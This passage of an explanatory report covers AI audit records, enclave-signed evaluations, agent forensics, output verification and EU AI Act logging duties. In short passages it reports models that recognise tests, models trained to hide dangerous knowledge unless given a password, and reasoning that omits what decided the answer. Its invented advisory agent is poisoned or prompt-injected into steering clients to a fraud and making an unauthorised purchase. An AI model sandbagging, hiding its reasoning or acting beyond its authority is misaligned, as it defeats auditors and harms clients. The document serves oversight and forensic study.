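The enclave takes about nine minutes to produce a 1,000-token answer. The paper's overhead figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor with a graphics chip. Based on the measured costs, the enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the graphics chip. The researchers expect an overhead of about five times once the whole system runs on graphics chips with their own enclaves.

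Progress since then has been modest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the non-profit OpenMined tested a similar arrangement with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The test used enclaves on Nvidia's H100 graphics chips, but only for small systems that were not in commercial use.

#### What the reader still has to trust

The signed score is only as trustworthy as the company that makes the hardware. In the prototype that company is Amazon, which also develops AI models, so its hardware would be a poor choice for auditing its own models. Researchers have broken into several kinds of enclave, for instance by giving the processor false information about where its memory is. The auditor could run the test on hardware from two manufacturers so that a forger would have to defeat both, but then breaking into either one would be enough to steal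 the weights and the questions.

Testing the compressed model raises a small version of the Llama 4 problem. In one variant of the scheme, customers use the full model, but the test covers only the compressed one, which an enclave certifies it made from the full model. Schnabl and colleagues call this test a valid approximation, although the two versions scored 7.5 points apart on MMLU.

The enclave also releases only the overall score. This protects the questions, but anyone who thinks the grader made mistakes has no transcripts to check. An enclave could save encrypted transcripts and give the key to a court or a second auditor.

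#### Proofs without special hardware

Zero-knowledge proofs do not require trusting a chip manufacturer. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used them to show that a model with secret weights had achieved a stated score. The test inputs were public, so a developer could have trained the model on them. zkLLMPoT closed this loophole in 2026. Schnabl and colleagues describe the 2024 method as orders of magnitude slower than theirs.

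### What laboratories and financial auditors keep

Very few consumer product tests come with a cryptographic proof. A manufacturer often pays the laboratory that tests its brake pads, and buyers rely on the result because an outside body checks that the laboratory follows the rules.

The international standard for testing and calibration laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025, last revised in 2017. A laboratory must record enough for someone to repeat the test under conditions as close as possible to the original. Staff must record each observation when they make it. If somebody corrects a figure, the laboratory must keep both versions, with the date and the name of the person who made the change. It must also show that its method suits the purpose and estimate the uncertainty of its measurements.

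An AI testing team could adopt these rules almost unchanged. Repeating a test should be easier, since copies of the model's weights and the test questions don't spoil as water samples do. The methods are the difficult part, because two teams asked whether a chatbot is safe may measure different things, whereas two laboratories measuring lead in the same water should agree within a known margin.

Financial auditors rank evidence by where it came from, which is a more useful approach for anyone who distrusts the custodian. The comparisons below follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the US. The AI examples apply the same idea.

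| Principle | In a company's accounts | In an AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| An independent source is better than the company | A bank's letter, rather than the company's ledger | A cloud provider's usage records, rather than the developer's list of training runs |
| Direct evidence is better than indirect | Counting the stock, rather than asking the manager | Running the test, rather than reading the developer's report |
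| Company records count for more if its controls work | A ledger that two people must approve, rather than an open spreadsheet | A log whose hashes an outsider holds, rather than a plain file |
| Originals are better than copies | The signed contract, rather than a scan | Raw transcripts, rather than a slide of results |

Ignoring the first principle can be disastrous. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. According to press reports, its auditor had for several years accepted documents about the money from a trustee instead of asking the bank.

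Auditors must also keep working papers, the file that shows how they reached their opinion. Under the PCAOB's rules, an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit should be able to understand from the file what the team did, found and concluded. The firm keeps the file for seven years. Once it has closed the file, nobody may remove anything, and whoever adds a document must give the date, their name and the reason.

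For AI, working papers would often be the only way for a second expert to check the work of an auditor who had seen a model's secret weights. They should include the auditor's failed and abandoned tests, since an auditor who wants to keep a client also has reason to report only the best run.

### Grading an audit by the auditor's access

An auditor can collect strong evidence only if the company allows it. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access, which lets an auditor send prompts and read the answers, is not enough for a rigorous audit. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the weights and the calculations inside the model, and grey-box access is somewhere between the two.

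Brundage and colleagues turned this idea into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most advanced developers. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor can use | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, a few internal documents, written statements from the company | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
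| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, decision records, interviews | Anything outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
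| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across all systems, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At the first level, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for which model the public will get. At the second, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and compares statistical patterns in the answers to check that the audited model is the one in use. Such a check would probably have detected the Llama 4 mismatch.

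Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. These targets are realistic, but at AAL-2 the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, which the other side in a lawsuit may dispute. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. Until audits reach those levels, a court should treat an audit report as evidence about what the auditor examined directly, and give less weight to anything the auditor accepted from the company.

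Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to specify the model version, safety settings and deployment method it covers, and to lapse when any of these changes materially. The audit record therefore has to be linked to the log of which version was live on which day, so that investigators can tell whether the certificate covered the model that caused an accident.

Brundage and colleagues say that if a company withholds records without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, meaning it should assume the worst about what is missing. Similarly, a financial auditor who can't get enough evidence has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. This gives the company a reason to keep complete records, provided the auditor can afford to lose its business. In other fields, auditors may start to lose their independence when one client provides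 10% or 15% of their fees. There are so few frontier AI companies that a specialist auditor could easily exceed that share with a single contract. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would no longer let the audited company pay the auditor.

### The outside auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control in the two-page text. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. An independent board committee receives the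 reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

All of this is voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies each agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The order is also awkward, because auditors need criteria to audit against, and these auditors may start work a month before the companies finish writing the minimum standards by which they will be judged.

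Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she would profit from stricter rules, but she is right that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. For example, one could hire a firm for three weeks of black-box testing while the other opened its training logs to auditors for a year. The four layers don't specify which records the auditor may see or how long anyone must keep the working papers. To judge these audits, outsiders would need to know at least the contract's scope, the auditor's other business with the company and which requests the company refused.

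### When the test itself is poor

A poor test proves very little, even if the developer keeps all nine items in the table, has an enclave sign the score and hires an honest auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. A weak test with impressive records would have that effect if a judge took the quality of the records as a sign that the test was good.

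A record of how many questions were asked helps readers judge how much a result shows. If the 500 questions are a random sample of the questions that matter, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about three points either way, so a rival's 87% may be due to chance. Rare failures are harder to measure. If M gives no dangerous answers to 500 test prompts, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence. In a service with a million conversations a day, that would be 6,000 dangerous answers. An auditor who writes "we found no dangerous answers" should therefore also state how many prompts the team tried.

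Validity, meaning whether a test measures what people use it to judge, is harder to fix. T might consist of multiple-choice exam questions, while the hospital's patients describe their symptoms badly and leave out other medicines they take. M could also have seen the questions during training, which a dated hash of the training data can help to rule out. But no record can make an exam measure how well M advises patients. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, raises the concern that the methods may also be falling behind the models.

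Still, the objection is a reason to build better tests, and good records let outsiders find out that a test is bad. A doctor who has the questions and transcripts can read fifty of M's answers and explain what the exam missed, which she couldn't do from the 85% score alone.

Records are least helpful when a model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Similarly, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. The laboratories had recorded their measurements correctly, and a hash of the software would have been the same in the laboratory and on the road. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

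Language models can recognise tests without a programmer writing a rule for it. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline. A model that recognises a test may not act on it. But in 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that developers can train a model to hide dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contains a password. If an enclave ran an ordinary test on that model, it would sign a low score for dangerous knowledge even though the model has that knowledge.

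Auditors can check the model's written reasoning, if the developer keeps it with the transcripts, or its internal calculations for signs that it recognised a test. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and methods for reading its internal calculations are still imperfect. Auditors can also compare the model's test answers with its answers to real patients at the hospital. For that, they need records of those conversations, with the model version and settings attached to each one.

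## Records of deployed systems and how incidents are reconstructed

Records of live use matter most after an incident, when investigators must work out what a system did and why. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, by Ali Dehghantanha and Sajad Homayoun, follows an invented incident through an investigation. A financial advisory firm gives its clients an AI assistant that runs on another company's model. The assistant has standing instructions, a searchable store of documents, each client's history, and a tool that can carry out transactions after a policy check. Over several weeks it begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorised transaction.

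Several possible causes would look much the same to a client who lost money. Someone may have planted bad examples in the fine-tuning data or put a false document in the store. The assistant may have followed instructions hidden in a message (prompt injection). The provider may have updated the model, or the policy check may have been too weak.

### What each party can find out

The model's provider has white-box access, and the regulator starts with black-box access. The firm has grey-box access, which covers everything around the model but not its weights or training data.

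| | Advisory firm | Model provider | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can collect | Prompts, client histories, the document store, tool calls, policy-check logs | Model weights, fine-tuning data, training settings | Reported answers, and whatever the firm hands over |
| What it preserves | A copy of the store, and exported logs with hashes | Signed copies of the weights and data | Transcripts, and the version names it was given |
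| What it finds | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the policy checks ran as configured | The steering is linked to poisoned fine-tuning examples | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its cause could be the model or its inputs |
| Confidence | Medium | High | Low |

The regulator's confidence is low partly because it learns that the provider has already updated the model. The regulator can study a surrogate, a model that imitates the original, but the surrogate may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the original.

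The firm's findings may deserve less than medium confidence. The firm had to rerun prompts to test the suspect document, and the reruns used the new version of the model unless the provider had kept the old one available. If the update removed the fault, the document would appear harmless even if it had contributed to the incident. Also, a policy check can run as configured and still allow a transaction it should have blocked.

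The provider's high confidence also needs a caveat, because the provider used training data attribution, which estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe such methods as often approximate, sensitive to assumptions and hard for others to reproduce. The provider also has a stake in the result, since the finding shifts blame to the firm if the firm supplied the fine-tuning examples. The three confidence levels reflect how much each investigator could examine but don't account for an investigator's possible liability, so an outside expert should have the same access as the provider.

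### What disappears first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order of collection for AI systems that, like the one in RFC 3227, starts with the most short-lived evidence:

| | Evidence | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the AI chips, which holds the model's intermediate calculations | New calculations overwrite it within or between requests |
| 2 | The context, meaning all the text the model received, including instructions and retrieved documents | It usually disappears with the request unless the software logs it |
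| 3 | Messages and tool calls in transit | They survive only if somebody was recording the traffic |
| 4 | Working memory of the server and the agent software | Investigators can copy it in principle, but lack good tools for reading it |
| 5 | Logs of requests and answers | They are usually easy to copy if logging was on |
| 6 | The document store | It changes whenever somebody adds, edits or removes a document |
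| 7 | Saved tool calls and the agent's memory files | They last if the agent software keeps them |
| 8 | Model weights and checkpoints | They are fairly stable, but only their holder can copy them |
| 9 | Training data and the history of the training | They are the most stable, and usually stay with the original developer |

If a client complains six weeks later, the first four items will be gone unless somebody arranged to record them. The firm has the next three on its systems, and the provider usually has the last two. The client has only a bank statement and part of a conversation on a phone. The client has neither the full context, which could show whether the model was given a false document, nor the training data, which could show whether somebody had planted bad examples.

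So the most telling evidence is out of the client's reach for two reasons, which need different remedies. A court can order a provider to produce training data years later, but it can't recover a context that nobody saved, so the firm has to start recording it before anything goes wrong. Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, August 26 2026* (2026) describes a new guide to the evidence left by OpenAI's products, which covers the logs a customer must switch on in advance and how quickly the data expires.

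### What one real agent leaves behind

OpenClaw is a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer and can use models from outside providers. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed OpenClaw on a test machine, carried out one action at a time and copied the disk after each. By comparing successive copies, they could see which files each action had changed.

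The session transcripts were the richest source. They contain the user's messages, each tool call with its arguments, and the tool's reply. Deleting a session only renames its transcript, so an investigator can still read it. OpenClaw also keeps separate runtime logs. If a tool call appears in those logs but not in the transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript. But the software deletes log files more than 24 hours old, so this comparison soon becomes impossible.

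OpenClaw doesn't save the full context. Gruber and Hilgert could partly rebuild it from old configuration files, memory files and the transcript. But if the user had edited a memory file by hand, the transcript would not show the earlier wording.

The transcripts can also mislead a reader about who asked for something. When the main agent gives a task to a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the instruction as coming from the "user". An investigator who has only that file could blame a person for a request that the main agent wrote. Some of a transcript's contents, such as details of tool calls, may also never have appeared on the user's screen, so they are weak evidence of what the user knew.

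Other agent software leaves less evidence. In an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for teams of agents, investigators recovered no structured record of tool calls.

### A usable record of one action

Ojewale and colleagues propose a short list of fields for every event in an audit trail: an identifier, the time, the system, who or what acted, the type of event, the model, data set and deployment involved, the details, and hashes that link the event to the previous one. The same fields work for a manager's approval and a chatbot's answer, but for an agent's action, most of the useful information is in the details field.

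The table below shows what a full record of the advisory firm's unauthorised transaction could contain. In this version, with invented details, the agent spends $40,000 of a client's savings on a fraudulent bond.

| What to record | Example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:11 UTC, 12 May | Whether the provider's update came before the purchase |
| Model and configuration | Exact model version, serving software, temperature 0.7, random seed | Which system an expert has to examine |
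| Full context | All 31,000 tokens, in the order the model received them | Whether anything told the agent to buy the bond |
| Retrieved documents | Bond factsheet, hash 77e0..., added on 9 May by the account "import-3" | Who put the false document in the store |
| Tool call and reply | Buy bond, $40,000; "completed", order 58213 | Whether the agent or the tool made the mistake |
| Identity and authority | Lindqvist's session; credential 8812, purchases up to $5,000 | Who was logged in, and what they had allowed |
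| Policy check | Policy version 14, "allow" | Whether the rule was too loose |
| Human approval | None requested | Whether a person should have seen the purchase |
| Links | The provider's request number; hash of the previous record | Which entries in other logs to compare |

This record shows that the policy check ran as configured and that the configuration was wrong. Lindqvist's credential allowed purchases of up to $5,000, but policy version 14 let through $40,000. The record also identifies the account that added the false factsheet, which investigators can examine next.

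*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents involving agents, distinguishes between a malfunctioning tool, the wrong choice of tool, wrong arguments and an unsuitable sequence of calls. An investigator needs the records of all the surrounding actions to detect an unsuitable sequence. The paper also recommends tracking each tool's authentication tokens, the credentials that let an agent use it. The log should contain a credential's number and limits but not the secret, because anyone who read the log could then use the credential.

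An agent should not be able to write to its own audit log, and the policy entry in the log has to describe the rule that applied at the time. *CATP* (2026), a design for signed authorisation receipts, copies the hash of the policy from the entry made when the check ran, rather than computing it from the current policy file. Otherwise a firm could tighten a rule in June and then produce a receipt suggesting that the stricter version applied in May. The paper acknowledges that a receipt can't prove that the computer was trustworthy or carried out the steps in the stated order.

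#### What counts as an approval

An approval record should include what the person saw, what they changed and how long they had, because a name and a time alone don't show that anyone considered the action. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hospital whose AI assistant drafts notes after appointments. Several months later, staff notice that patients with abnormal test results are getting late follow-up. Clinicians had formally approved every note, so investigators need to know how often they accepted the drafts with hardly any changes. If a doctor approved nearly all of them unedited within a few seconds, the approvals are weak evidence that anyone checked the advice.

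Ojewale and colleagues want each waiver to have an owner, a reason and limits. The system could also enforce an order of events, such as an approval before each release.

#### Privacy and storage

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the information investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools. It suggests that developers either include this information in incident reports or keep it for investigators who ask. Full contexts contain private conversations and sometimes trade secrets, so for routine use the main audit trail can hold hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller logs that fewer people may open.

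Storage is a weaker objection. A context of 31,000 tokens is roughly 120 kilobytes of English text, so 100,000 actions a day with contexts of that size would take about 12 gigabytes before compression. Much of that text is repeated instructions, which the firm needs to store only once.

Ojewale and colleagues accept that even a complete record shows the order of events without proving that one caused another. To find out whether the factsheet caused the purchase, an investigator would want to run the agent again.

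### Why a replay may give a different answer

A model's temperature controls how randomly it picks each token. At zero it always picks the most likely one, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test of this. The researchers gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

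All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result:

```
(0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 = 0
0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) = 0.1
```

A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers, which can change the results slightly. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text. The answer therefore depends partly on how busy the server was, which an ordinary log doesn't record.

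The eight answers with "New York City" are as genuine as the other 992, so a replay that differs from the log doesn't by itself show that anyone altered the log.

The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after they improved one component. A firm might accept that delay for transactions but not for casual chat.

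This fix works only if the investigator has the same hardware and software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, reports that the number and type of graphics chips can also change the answers. The effect is larger in models that write out long reasoning, because an early rounding difference can change the reasoning that follows.

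Agents' behavior also varies for other reasons. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of regular tasks. Its memory files change between runs, and outside services may reply differently. A replay should therefore use the recorded context and tool replies. Calling a live tool might also repeat the original action, such as buying a bond.

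### Checking a logged answer against the stated model

An investigator can avoid much of this problem by checking the logged answer instead of generating a new one. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed such a check for models whose weights the checker has. Most sampling software picks a token by giving every candidate a score from the model, adding a random number and taking the highest total. With the seed, the checker can reproduce the random numbers:

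1. The provider logs the prompt, the answer, the settings and the seed.
2. The checker feeds the prompt and the logged answer into a trusted copy of the model.
3. At each position, the checker works out which token the model and the seed would have picked.
4. If the logged token is different, the checker measures how far its total falls short:

```
gap = (s_best + T × g_best) - (s_logged + T × g_logged)
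```

5. The checker averages the gaps and compares the result with the gaps that honest differences in hardware produce.

Here, s is the model's score for a token, g is the random number and T is the temperature. If the tokens match, the gap is zero. Because the checker always continues from the logged text, one early difference doesn't carry over to later tokens. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs.

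The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. A value of 1 means the check perfectly separated altered set-ups from honest ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The values cover only settings of the check that would wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights compressed to 4 bits | Compressed working memory | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
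|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A compressed model is a close copy of the original, so a switch to an entirely different model should be easier to detect. One answer of a few hundred tokens may be enough to detect such a switch. Detecting subtler changes takes thousands of tokens, usually from many conversations, and the result applies to the whole batch rather than to the disputed answer. The check missed the small change in temperature here, but could detect it when the checker had the same hardware and software as the provider.

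The check might also expose a forged log, because invented text would rarely match the tokens that the seed would have produced. But up to 2% of tokens mismatch even in a genuine log, so a single altered word could be hard to spot. And if the forged answer is as short as "yes", the firm could try seeds until one produced it. To prevent this, an outsider should receive a hash of the seed before the conversation starts.

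#### When an honest provider fails the check

In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that offered the same open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each company 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, where the check needs no seed. Two companies gave results consistent with the set-up they advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explained much of the difference. A failed check therefore shows that a company's set-up differs from the checker's, but finding the cause takes further investigation.

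#### Fingerprints and proofs

A provider can make short answers easier to check by saving a fingerprint (a compressed copy of some of the model's internal calculations) with each token. With these fingerprints, Karvonen and colleagues could detect the 4-bit compression from as few as two tokens. But fingerprints don't show that the model generated the words, because a company could write a harmless answer itself, run it through the real model and save genuine fingerprints. The check with the seed therefore protects better against forgery.

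Both methods require the weights, so outsiders can't use them on closed models. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this problem but are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights, so a 300-token answer would take nine days.

#### Testing a service from outside

Customers can also test a closed model by comparing a suspect reseller's service with the developer's official one. *KBF* (2026) does this using the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. In tests on 16 commercial services, it detected all 155 substitutions and wrongly rejected none of 16 genuine cases. With so few genuine cases, the rate of false accusations could still be as high as about 17%, at 95% confidence.

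*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for detecting when a service secretly sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The test requires the weights of the advertised model but only the text of the service's answers, and it allows a false-alarm rate of up to 10% for an honest service. That rate is low enough for deciding which services to investigate, but too high to prove misconduct without other evidence.

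Both methods test what a service is running now, so if a reseller passes in September, its customers still don't know which model they were using in March.

### Model version attestation

Model version attestation would establish which model produced an answer, through a verifiable, timestamped link between the observed output and the exact model, configuration and context behind it. In a simple form, the provider's signed receipt for each answer would also include hashes of the weights and settings. After the advisory incident, the regulator could use the receipt to demand the exact version that had dealt with the client, even if the provider had since replaced it.

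Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this a missing capability. One obstacle is that no single party knows everything the statement has to cover. The provider knows the weights, but the advisory firm knows which documents its software retrieved and what the tools returned. The firm may also buy access through a reseller that rewrites requests or answers. *AEX* (2026) proposes that each intermediary sign a receipt for any change it makes, so that an investigator can trace the final answer back to the original. Ojewale and colleagues suggest signed pointers, which would let the firm refer in its own record to an entry in the provider's log without revealing what the entry contains.

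Another obstacle is that a provider could run a cheap model and sign the record with the name of an expensive one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use, including ways of verifying them. Fifteen relied on technology that was already commercially available, but the paper found that they are ready to use only if the company running the model cooperates, which it may not do in a lawsuit over that model.

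Trusted hardware would make records harder to falsify. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which a signed hardware report included the hash of an agent's result, so nobody could swap the result and keep a valid report. However, the experiment used a label in place of a real model's hash, so it showed only that the method can work. The method also can't show that the model would give the same answer again.

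The statement also has to cover the software around the model, because a bug there can change the model's answers without changing a hash of the weights. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a bug in its serving software that had gone undetected for weeks. The bug kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

Providers may also have little commercial reason to issue such statements. Each one would cost them a little and could help a future claimant.

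### Whether a model's explanation is evidence

Many models write out reasoning before they act, and an agent's transcript may include it. Suppose the advisory agent wrote, "The client wants a steady income, so this bond is suitable." If the log is sound, it shows that the model produced those words before the purchase. It is much weaker evidence that the client's wish for income led to the purchase.

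In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. They added hints to the answer to test questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better or worse. The experiment shows that a model can produce sensible reasoning that omits what decided its answer. If a hidden instruction made the advisory agent choose the bond, its reasoning might cover only the client's income.

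The transcript may not contain the reasoning itself. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning the provider sends, and the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini send a summary and an encrypted version of it. They thought the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash were insightful and comprehensive. But an investigator can't tell what a summary omits without the original, which the provider controls.

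An explanation requested later is even weaker evidence. If the firm asks the agent in June why it bought the bond in May, the model composes an answer from whatever records are in its context. The calculations from May are gone, and the provider may have replaced the model.

Changing the inputs is a better way to find the cause. Suppose an expert runs the recorded context 200 times, half with the false factsheet and half without. If the agent buys the bond in 40 of the runs with the factsheet and two of the runs without it, the factsheet clearly made a difference, whether or not the agent's reasoning mentioned it. This test requires the full context and the right version of the model.

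Written reasoning is still worth keeping because investigators can use it to choose which inputs to test and to show what warnings were available. If the agent wrote, "This product is not on the approved list," and then bought it anyway, the firm's log contained a warning that its monitoring could have caught, whether or not the sentence describes how the model reached its decision.

### The Minab school strike

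On 28 February 2026 a missile struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon had hit 1,000 targets in 24 hours using an AI platform that runs Anthropic's model Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

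Amodei also said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies because, as Amnesty International USA quotes him, "a human made that final call, not Claude". The military's procedures require a human decision, but without records of this strike, he could not know how much the person who approved it had relied on Claude.

The provider could reach the strongest evidence in the advisory incident, but here the provider had the model and its chief executive could not say how the military had used it. An investigator would need to establish whether Claude suggested the target, ranked it or only summarised reports about it. The model's context would show which intelligence it received and how old that intelligence was. The approval record would have to show what the officer saw and how much time they had to check it. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, though many officers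 may have been working at once.

Newsweek reported in November 2026 that press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the platform, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Over the summer, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would limit the defense secretary's travel funds until he releases the Pentagon's investigation. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

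## Legal duties to create and keep records

Few laws require a company to keep the records that an investigator would need after an AI incident. The most detailed is the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation whose duties mostly concern "high-risk" systems. These include AI that sorts job applicants, sets credit scores, marks exams or identifies people by their faces, and AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices.

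Much AI falls outside that definition. The agent that emailed a client's file to a press address would probably not be high-risk. The assistant that bought a fraudulent bond probably wouldn't be either, because the only financial uses on the list are credit scoring and life and health insurance. Cars come under separate vehicle rules. Companies that make large general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them, but the Act's logging duty doesn't cover the models themselves.

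### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act separates the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it at work. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law after the July 2026 amendments, contains these duties for high-risk systems:

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 18 | Provider | Write technical documentation before the system goes on sale, update it, and keep it for 10 years after that date |
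| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 21 and 74 | Provider | Give authorities the logs, documentation and data sets they need, and in some cases the source code |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents |

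Article 12 requires logging of events that help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and that let the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use. It sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The provider of a hiring tool decides for itself which events serve these purposes, and might log every applicant's score but not the model version that produced it.

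None of these articles requires a hash, a signature or a copy outside the company. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. That covers an intruder, but not an administrator who edits the log on the provider's instructions.

A company that fails to keep its logs risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Giving the authorities misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. The Act lets authorities punish a company for a false log but doesn't make false logs easier to detect.

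#### After a serious incident

A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure or there is a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete.

The provider must also investigate. Until it has told the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This is a sensible rule with several holes:

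- The provider has to inform the authorities but not wait for an answer. It could send a message at noon and replace the model at one o'clock. A dangerous fault may need a repair that fast, but the rule doesn't tell the provider to save the old version first.
- The rule applies to changes made during an investigation, so a provider could argue that a scheduled update or an automatic deletion is something else.
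- It binds the provider and not the deployer, which may hold the document store and the records of tool calls.
- Article 73 is missing from the list of duties that carry the €15 million fine, so each member state decides what a breach costs.

### When the duties start

Most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

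Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties will apply to systems already on sale by then only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. Under the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the date the first unit went on sale counts for every later unit of the same design. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without the logging duty if it left the design unchanged. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

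Article 73 of the Act was not postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are postponed, so it probably has little effect before December 2027.

### The unfinished logging standards

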